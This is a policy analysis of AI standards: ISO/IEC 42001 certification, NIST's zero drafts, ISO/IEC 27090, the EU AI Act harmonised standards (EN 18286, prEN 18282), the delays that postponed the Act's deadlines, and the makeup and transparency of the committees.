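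Microsoft's crosswalk leaves out the guidance on deployment, which is the closest match for NIST's outcome on whether to proceed. It lists the preceding clause, on verification, twice, and one of those entries was probably meant to be the deployment clause.

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot may give dangerous instructions in at most one of every 100 test attempts, and the chatbot gives them in three. If the developer has adopted the control on deployment and made this limit a release requirement, it cannot release the chatbot and still conform. An auditor could establish the breach from the developer's records. The ISO/IEC text is stronger on this point than the AI RMF, which gives an auditor no comparable power.

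The developer could instead raise the limit to five before release, record its reasons and have the responsible manager accept the extra risk. The guidance in Annex B even lists a system's "performance requirements" among the things to reconsider when the system fails its evaluation. A competitor could choose a limit of five from the start, and both companies could be certified.

The auditor would still have some grounds for finding that a developer does not conform. Risk assessments must be able to produce valid and comparable results, which rules out a test that nobody could repeat. The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and the consequences for society, so a developer that had never considered dangerous instructions would not conform. On these subjects ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than the UK's AI code, which left out most harm that AI might do to others. But the standard gives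 the auditor no figure, or even a description of an unacceptable result, with which to reject a limit of five.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to supply standards bodies with text directly. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough preliminary drafts of standards for others to develop. NIST says the formal process is slow and leaves out many kinds of expertise that AI standards need, so it gathers comments first and submits a nearly finished text with the proposal for new work. DSIT did much the same before it went to ETSI.

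The pilot is producing documents on two of the four topics NIST first offered, according to Dunietz's NIST slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. It may later cover the other two, which are AI concepts and terms, and technical measures for AI-generated content.

| | Documentation | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Topic as NIST announced it in March 2025 | Documentation of system and data characteristics for transparency among those who build and use AI | "Methods and metrics" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
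| Scope in July 2026 | Guidance for documents that the public can read, with lists of fields that "should or could" be included | A general framework that does not focus on specific methods |
| Text so far | Outline in September 2025 and first public draft in July 2026 | Outline |
| Submitted to a standards body by 30 July 2026 | None reported | None reported |

The documentation draft is further ahead. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) covered the documentation of AI datasets and models, and Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) developed this into a first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans further rounds of input before submitting a final text. NIST has said the next revision may be the last.

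The testing draft changed more between announcement and outline. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) lists the original topic, which was to provide methods and metrics. NIST now plans a framework built on "organization-defined requirements and objectives", and its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* sets out the framework's direction and structure. The agency says it adjusted the topics after hearing from stakeholders and to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, but does not say whether anyone objected to specific methods.

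This is a clearer case of generalisation than the AI RMF, because the same project moved from methods to a framework for choosing them. The change also happened inside NIST, before an international committee had seen the text, so foreign delegates and consensus rules cannot fully explain general wording.

NIST took a similar approach in its draft TEVV-Athlon Framework of August 2026, which is separate from the zero drafts. The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of "relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

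NIST expects its zero drafts to change again in the formal process. Sixteen months into the project, however, it had not reported submitting either draft, so there was no standard to compare them with. The pilot may still save time later, but there is no evidence yet that it can.

### Security advice in ISO/IEC 27090

The main new ISO/IEC text on AI security is ISO/IEC 27090, which the information security committee wrote separately from the AI committee's work on ISO/IEC 42001. Its title seems to have become firmer shortly before publication. The final draft that ISO/IEC registered in March 2026 was called "Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems". By June, the English title in DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) no longer included "Guidance for", although the German title still called the document a guide.

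The content of ISO/IEC 27090 seems to have remained guidance. Its scope, published with the standard in October (ISO/IEC, 2026), says it "aims to provide information" about threats and how to detect and mitigate them. ISO's abstract describes it as guidance, and an ISO27001security news item quotes its objective as identifying "recommended measures". Unlike EN 304 223, the standard therefore gives auditors no requirements to certify against.

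The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. For each, about a page describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to the stages of the AI lifecycle and to the assets at risk. A security team could find this more useful than the broad duties in ISO/IEC 42001, which names poisoning and model theft as examples but explains neither.

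ISO27001security has criticised the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and threats from a company's own staff. The standard covers threats to the owner of an AI system, but not harm that people could do to others with one. DSIT set much the same scope for the UK code.

No one has shown that the text of ISO/IEC 27090 came from a government code. Work on the standard began before the NCSC published its guidelines in 2023 and before DSIT drafted its code, so neither can have been the starting point, though delegates might have drawn on them later. The one documented claim of a contribution concerns the AI Exchange, a community project at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an association of security specialists. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, told OWASP's board that the Exchange had successfully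 contributed its security framework to the standard (van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*). He was describing his own project's contribution and did not identify which passages the committee used.

### What a certificate can tell a buyer

There are good reasons to word a standard as generally as ISO/IEC 42001. It is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI, in sectors such as health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. A test for dangerous chatbot answers would be pointless for a system that schedules trains. General wording also makes a standard easier for countries to adopt. India's national body adopted the whole text "without deviations", which would have been less likely if the standard had fixed an acceptable error rate for decisions on loans or medical treatment.

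The shared template makes certification cheaper to organise, because a company that already has a certified information security system can add AI to the same audits, policies and management reviews. The IEC lists cost savings among the standard's benefits, but it does so on the catalogue page where it sells the standard.

The best defence of general duties is that AI risk is hard to measure. NIST warned in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure it, and that companies could game or oversimplify the measurements. If a committee writes a weak test into an international standard, companies may train their models to pass it, and replacing the test could take years. If the standard instead requires companies to choose suitable tests and review them, they can change their tests as new methods appear.

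That argument justifies leaving out a particular test, but not every minimum result or a rule on what to do when risks are catastrophic. NIST wrote such a rule without naming any test. ISO/IEC could have required companies to withhold a system until its remaining risks met their own criteria, which would have suited a train operator as well as an AI developer.

A certificate therefore shows a buyer only that a company has a process, follows it and keeps records. Those requirements would expose a developer that released models without any assessment. The certificate does not show how often a model produces dangerous instructions, or whether two certified developers accept similar risks. HITRUST's *What about ISO 42001* recommends using the standard alongside "more prescriptive frameworks". HITRUST sells certification against one such framework, but the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports its point.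 The EU, which wanted requirements for products, also judged that ISO/IEC texts did not fit its AI Act.

Each company sets the scope of its own management system, and the standard allows that scope to cover only part of an organisation. In principle, a developer could certify the division that sells a chatbot and leave out the one that trains the underlying model. The developer would have to consider relevant risks and legal obligations when setting the scope, and must put the scope in writing, so a buyer can ask to see it.

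A buyer would learn more from the risk criteria, the statement of applicability and the test results, which show how much risk the company accepts, which controls it rejected and how the model performed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to make its chosen controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and imposes no general duty to publish test results.

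## Why EU harmonised standards for the AI Act were written afresh

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. When the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these in 2023, ISO/IEC had already published or was preparing standards on several of the same subjects. The Commission still wanted new texts for much of the Act, because ISO/IEC standards mostly help an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people from the risks of a particular system.

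### From request to citation

A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through seven steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies.
3. National bodies run a public enquiry on the draft and collect comments.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and CEN's and CENELEC's national members vote on it.
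5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the Act.
7. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the formal assessment comes late, when any change would mean reopening a finished standard. To catch problems earlier, Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors", but they do not draft the standards. JTC 21 pointed out in slides for the Council of the European Union that national authorities can also follow the work from inside their own country's committee.

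The request now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), justifies involving public authorities at every stage as a way to avoid objections after the text is finished. The Commission raised such objections when it placed restrictions on EN 18031, the standard for connected radio equipment.

The request also requires an annex, usually numbered ZA, that matches each clause of the standard to an article of the Act. The annex must distinguish the clauses a company needs for legal compliance from the rest, and list any legal requirement the standard leaves out. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering a legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC classify the annex as informative, but a company needs it to work out how far its presumption of conformity extends.

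When a standard relies on outside documents, the Commission wants the references to be clear and specific, and it tells drafters to avoid chains of them. ETSI's first specification on AI security would have had trouble meeting these rules, because it described 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it.

### The test for imported texts

The Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to base a harmonised standard fully or partly on an international standard, including one from ISO/IEC, but only if the text is compatible with the "purpose and approach" of the Act. To be compatible, it must be consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with EU values. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the standard must point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails.

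The request, like the Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation using the guide normally starts from its own objectives.

Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects qualified applicants with disabilities. A company considering only its own objectives might conclude that few applicants will complain and that the financial risk is small. Under the Act, the company must address the harm to applicants regardless of its own financial risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the Act because it also covers harm to individuals and societies, but it lets each company decide how much of that risk to accept.

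The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), analysed how well existing standards fitted the Act. An early study by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that international standards already covered part of the Act's requirements, and that planned European work would fill many of the gaps. In October 2024 the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* was more specific about what was missing:

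- **The wrong focus.** International standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and to describe organisations more than products.
- **Too little that binds.** Documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. This excludes ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management in its present form, and would also exclude ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on AI security threats that came out two years later.
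- **Older technology.** Existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those that use generative AI.

The JRC also warned that a standard with too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if the requirements were abstract or open-ended.

In its request, the Commission asks for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but the JRC did not expect many fixed thresholds. It doubted that a general standard could set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, because the error rate that is tolerable for a medical device is little guide to what is tolerable for a recruitment tool. It wanted rules for choosing a threshold and for proving that the choice serves the Act's aims.

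A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) will therefore often still set its own figure, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. But it will have to justify the figure in terms of harm to people, and an authority can challenge the justification. This duty is stricter than applying the company's own risk criteria, though two providers could still justify different figures.

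### Ten subjects, one finished standard

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. The table combines the gaps the JRC identified with the latest published status. The entries on quality management and conformity assessment draw on the Commission's FAQ and request rather than the JRC.

| Subject and article of the Act | What the new standard has to supply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
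| Risk management, Article 9 | A focus on harm to individuals, and tests of whether safeguards work | Under development |
| Data, Article 10 | Measures that address the system's own risks, and ways to check that data are representative, correct and complete | Under development |
| Record-keeping, Article 12 | A minimum set of information to log, and rules for planning and testing the logs | Under development |
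| Transparency, Article 13 | Firm requirements built on an ISO/IEC taxonomy, if it covers risks to people | Under development |
| Human oversight, Article 14 | Rules for selecting oversight measures and testing that they work | Under development |
| Accuracy, Article 15 | Rules for choosing and justifying metrics and thresholds | Under development |
| Robustness, Article 15 | General requirements, drawing on techniques in some ISO/IEC standards | Under development |
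| Cyber security, Article 15 | Measures against attacks specific to AI, alongside existing ISO/IEC security controls | Draft prEN 18282 went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management, Article 17 | A management system aimed at complying with the Act | EN 18286, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment, Article 43 | Procedures for providers that assess themselves and for outside assessors | Under development |

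The entries marked "under development" come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. That label can cover anything from an early draft to a text close to its final vote.

CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 is also writing a report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, on how the standards fit together. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

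### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission's FAQ gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that did not fit the Act, because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's. It had been the obvious candidate for adoption because it covers management systems, and Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, to cover Article 17.

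In ordinary quality management, "quality" refers to how well a product meets the requirements of customers and others. In CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), it can be understood as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. A company therefore cannot meet the standard merely by following its own policy.

The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with that draft, from October 2025. It draws partly on a comparison that BSI (2026) presented in a webinar.

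| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, enquiry draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems | Narrowed |
| Strategy for complying with the Act | None | Clause 4.4 | Added |
| Design, verification and validation | General process requirements, with controls that a company can leave out | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4, in the main text | Made mandatory for conformity |
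| Data management | Controls that a company can leave out | Clause 8.5, in the main text | Made mandatory for conformity |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Clause 9.4, on monitoring the system on the market | Redirected to the product |
| Reporting serious incidents under the Act | None | Clause 9.5 | Added |
| List of controls to choose from | 38 controls in Annex A | No such annex | Removed |

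The last change limits a company's discretion the most. JTC 21 put the corresponding subjects into the main clauses, where a provider must address them to claim conformity, instead of offering them as controls that a company can reject. It also separated risks to the working of the management system (clause 6.1) from risks in making the product (clause 8.1).

The draft describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, including how to estimate the effects on people, but this remained guidance because it is in an informative annex. The main text explicitly requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, so an assessor could object if a provider had ignored discrimination. The assessor could not, however, rely on the annex to insist that the provider consult the people affected.

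EN 18286 is still a management-system standard, and it does not set the level of accuracy or security that a given system must achieve. Providers need the other requested standards for that. This may help explain why EN 18286 was finished first, since JTC 21 could write it without agreeing on how to test a model.

Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of their work. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to ones in ISO/IEC 42001, and it does not require a provider to run a separate quality system. BSI, which sells standards and certification, describes EN 18286 as "not a replacement for 42001".

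CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Digital Policy Alert's entry lists no restriction like those on EN 18031, but any restrictions would appear in the decision itself.

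The legal effect of the citation is not entirely clear. The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but quality management comes under Article 17, in a separate section on the duties of providers. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act refers to a presumption of conformity with "requirements or obligations" in both sections, which suggests that legislators expect standards like EN 18286 to create one. Either way, EN 18286 does not give a provider any presumption that its system meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, data or security.

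### Why EN 304 223 does not count for Article 15

EN 304 223, the European Standard that began as the UK's AI code, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and has not cited EN 304 223 under the Act. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations, while the entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026) lists the AI Act and both versions of the Commission's request.

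A provider can still use its EN 304 223 records as evidence, but it would have to argue point by point that its system satisfies Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard, an authority would have to show that the system falls short.

JTC 21's own draft on the subject, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, differs from the ETSI standard in scope and structure.

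| Question | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282, May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | AI systems generally, except those built only for research | High-risk systems under the Act, though others can use it |
| Does it cover ordinary cyber security? | Partly, for example secure software supply chains | No, only risks specific to AI |
| How does it organise the measures? | 13 principles, from staff training to disposal | By type of attack or weakness, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each |
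| Does it cover red teaming? | No provision on it | A clause on "composite and red-team testing" |
| How does a tester judge the results? | A separate ETSI document, still unpublished, is to cover assessment | A clause on acceptance criteria |
| How does it relate to the Act? | It compares its roles with those in the Act | An annex matches its clauses to the Act's requirements |

JTC 21 restored red teaming, which the UK consultation had removed, and listed it with other adversarial testing under "Verification and testing requirements". It also wants its standard to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure works well enough.

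However, a clause on acceptance criteria may let the provider choose the figures, as the JRC expected for accuracy. JTC 21 also allows a provider to use another measure if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", and justify it in the technical documentation. The assessor then decides whether the justification is good enough. ETSI has a similar rule on unfulfilled recommendations for connected devices.

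The draft devotes only about a page to threats related to generative AI, compared with about two on data poisoning, although two years earlier the JRC had identified generative AI as a gap in existing standards. Many of the draft's other measures also apply to generative systems, and it defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

No public evidence shows that JTC 21 took any provision from ETSI's EN 304 223, although the Commission had told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, especially on cyber security, and to report on how they had done so. JTC 21 had time to use the standard, because ETSI adopted it five months before the JTC 21 draft went to enquiry. The draft has no normative references. It adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, and takes others from ISO/IEC 27000 and ISO/IEC 22989. The JTC 21 draft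 and EN 304 223 both deal with poisoned data and stolen models, but this isn't evidence of borrowing, because any competent text on AI security would cover them.

The draft harmonised standard therefore takes part of its vocabulary from an international text that could not itself become a harmonised standard, and some of the organisational focus that the JRC criticised came with it. The draft defines a cyber security risk in terms of "loss or disruption", adapting a definition from the Cyber Resilience Act, and adds a note about harm "to an organization", based on ISO/IEC 27000. Elsewhere, the draft uses the AI Act's definition of risk and mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. But a provider that relied on the note could give too little weight to an attack that hurts patients and costs the company almost nothing. JTC 21 can still correct this before publication.

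Some providers will have another way to meet the cyber security requirements of Article 15. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in that Act. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the regulation repeats it to make it easier to find. The maker's declaration of conformity has to cover the Article 15 requirements, so general product security will not be enough if it does not protect against attacks such as data poisoning.

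### How late standards changed the law

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC said the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In June the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

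That was already too late for the Act's timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
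| Uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for changing the dates. They said that the lack of standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. They also cited delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, so the dates might have changed even if the standards had been finished on time.

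Missing standards can also prevent manufacturers from avoiding an outside assessment. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid one if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, covers none of those requirements on its own. If the Act's duties applied today, these manufacturers would need an outside assessor.

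The delay could leave the public less protected well beyond 2028. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months, or 12 for AI in regulated products, to launch systems that may stay outside the rules. AI developers tend to change their systems often, which should limit the effect, but a system embedded in a long-lived product could remain exempt for years.

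The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for additional standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. The Parliament and Council want these to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet.

### Necessary care or a route that is too slow?

The EU caused part of the delay. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and the final law entered into force only in August 2024. JTC 21 therefore had about eight months with the final text before the first deadline. The Commission did not update its request to match the law until June 2025, after that deadline.

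There were also good reasons to draft slowly. The JRC noted that writing a standard from scratch takes longer than adopting an existing one, especially when the request calls for small companies and civil society groups to take part. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts include trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies.

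Errors also matter more when a standard has legal effect. The mistakes that survived ETSI's quick approval of EN 304 223 do little damage because that standard is voluntary. In a harmonised standard, a badly worded clause could let an unsafe product onto the market with a legal presumption that it complies, or lead the Commission to restrict the citation. EN 18286 took far longer, but the Commission cited it about three months after its adoption. This is some evidence for careful drafting, though it is only one case, and a management standard is easier to assess than one with tests.

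Not all of the delay came from careful work. The JRC reported in 2024 that committee members struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover, "testing the limits of decision-making processes in standardisation committees". These disagreements came before much of the detailed drafting. It is also harder to defend the delay as a necessary result of wide participation, because the measures of October 2025 handed the most delayed drafts to a small group. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission for more transparency about this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

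The process would lag behind AI even if every committee met its deadlines. The Commission defines the "state of the art" for these standards as accepted good practice, which it says need not include research that is still experimental. This protects companies from having to use unproven methods, but a new way of testing a model may have to become established before a committee starts writing it into a standard, which then takes years. That lag is tolerable for stable practices such as keeping records or reporting incidents, but much harder to accept for attacks on AI, which can change while a draft is out for comment.

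On balance, the decision to write new texts was sound, because the ISO/IEC standards did not meet the Act's requirements. The timetable was unsound, because the EU fixed dates for legal duties before the standards bodies had a final text to work from, and then had to move the dates.

The new dates leave limited room for further delay. The catalogue entry for the cyber security standard gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, after the late 2026 target. If the Commission then took as long to cite it as it took to cite EN 18286, the citation would come in April, less than eight months before the first duties apply. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so any standard delayed beyond then may need an extension or a new request. The Commission could also fill a gap with common specifications, which it would write itself. If neither is ready by December 2027, the duties will still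 apply, and providers will have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity.

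## Who writes the standards and how that shapes the text

The experts drafting the AI Act standards come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and civil society groups. JTC 21, the European AI committee, does not publish a list of their employers, and its working documents are confidential. Critics say large technology companies dominate the committee, but this is hard for outsiders to check.

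### How someone gets a seat

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. The committee doesn't pay them, so an employer or funder has to cover their time and travel, often for years. Some national bodies also charge for a seat. A small charity may struggle to keep even one person working on a draft, while a multinational can place staff on committees in several countries.

Companies join ETSI directly. Larger ones pay higher fees and get more votes when members vote individually, although national bodies decide on European Standards.

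The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. The European Commission described their roles in February 2026:

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | Runs the working group on operational aspects | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
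| ECOS | The environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads a task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

The grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the costs but acknowledges that the length of the process, the expense and a shortage of skilled people still hold these groups back. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described similar barriers at a hearing in March 2026, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. He said opportunities to take part were especially unequal at national level, where most experts get their seats.

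Smaller companies also have some influence through SBS, which represents them and runs the working group responsible for EN 18286, the quality management standard, and for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. But small developers may want light duties as much as large ones do.

None of the four organisations can vote on the final text, because only the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer group BEUC, argues that such groups need to influence the standards as well as take part in the process, and that the present system is poorly equipped to deal with AI's risks to consumers.

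### What consensus rewards

In standards bodies, consensus means general agreement, with no important interested party still opposed on a substantial point, but it does not require unanimity. The chair has to try to reconcile objections, usually by rewording the text.

A hypothetical provision might read "Developers shall test each model for poisoned training data before release". A developer's expert might object that no test can rule out poisoning in billions of web pages, while a consumer group's expert might refuse to change "shall" to "should". Both could probably accept "Developers shall take appropriate measures against data poisoning". This wording is still mandatory, but it lets developers choose the measures and gives an auditor much less to check.

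This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because the process favors participants who can keep objecting, which means attending the next meeting, bringing technical evidence and proposing other wording. A consumer group can do this too, but its opposition may lapse if its only expert is busy with another draft.

A more diverse committee can point out harms that engineers have overlooked, but it won't necessarily write firmer standards. More participants also raise more objections, and general wording is often the easiest way to reconcile them.

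Some of the choices are not technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) explains that the EU's system for product standards was meant to leave political decisions to EU institutions and only "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. That division is hard to maintain for AI. For example, JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, which went out for public comment in October 2026, will help determine what counts as fair under the AI Act.

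Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A recruitment tool shortlists half the qualified people in each group, which gives 30 men and 20 women. The tool passes a test that compares shortlisting rates among qualified applicants, but it may fail one that compares rates among all applicants, because it shortlisted 30% of the men and only 20% of the women. An engineer can run both tests, but choosing between them requires a view about what employers owe applicants.

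Equality bodies already judge whether algorithms discriminate. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that in 2025 the Dutch and French bodies both found that Facebook's algorithm for showing job adverts discriminated by gender. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over how the new standards will define fairness.

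### Counting the people in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, has led the criticism of JTC 21. It published a report on the committee in early 2025 and later complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

JTC 21's own figures seem to contradict this. In March 2025 its inclusiveness task group sent the experts a questionnaire on their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

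Both descriptions could be accurate. If 45 of 100 experts worked for industry and the other 55 were split among four groups, industry would be a minority but still by far the largest bloc. The "independents" category is also a problem because it could include consultants with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name the clients they represent.

The full results are on an online platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not give the number of responses or a figure for each group. The result could be misleading if the experts who answered differed from those who did not. A headcount cannot show who attends regularly, who drafts the text or whose objections change it.

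Official reporting adds little independent evidence. CEN must report each year on how it meets its legal duties on transparency and participation, and much of the data for its 2025 report came from a survey of its own members, the national standards bodies.

### What the public can read, and when

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members, and the buyers include companies that need the standards to comply with EU law. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice limited this model in a case brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, after the Commission refused their request for copies of certain harmonised standards.

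The Court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people must have free access to the law. By that reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it in October 2026, and the public is entitled to see it.

The judgment is less helpful to people who want to influence a standard, because a text is cited only after it is finished. Before that, the public's main chance to influence it is the enquiry, when anyone can comment on a complete draft through a national body. By then the experts have usually settled the structure and made many of the compromises.

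CEN and CENELEC rules say that working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part in a discussion. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is one of the few regular public sources on the work, but must refer readers to their national standards body for details of any unfinished standard.

Confidentiality may make engineers more willing to admit that a test fails on their employer's product, because the remark will not appear in the press. It may also protect the money that standards bodies earn from selling standards, which free drafts could reduce. Neither is a reason to keep the public from knowing which organisations took part.

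The Commission's proposed standardisation regulation would guarantee free access in law to standards developed under EU law and create repositories for them, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). This could make it harder to reuse ISO/IEC texts in European standards, because content that ISO and IEC sell could then become available for free. Adach lists the effect of access rules on the use of international standards among the problems that prompted the revision.

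### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first took its concerns to the Commission, which replied in January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. In May, it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with agendas and minutes from the working group on operational aspects. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission replied to the request on 28 August that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

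The group wanted the Commission to hold standards committees to rules like those for its own expert groups. The committees would have to publish their members' affiliations, their minutes and their working documents, and have a balanced representation of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice had referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of work on harmonised standards.

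The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the results, and made several arguments in its defence:

- **Oversight.** Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in the requirements.
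- **Access.** The 2024 judgment covered only standards cited in the Official Journal. Drafts, minutes and agendas had no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise.

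The last argument is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it is not a reason to refuse the narrower request for affiliations, because a committee can publish where its experts work without excluding any of them. On that request, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

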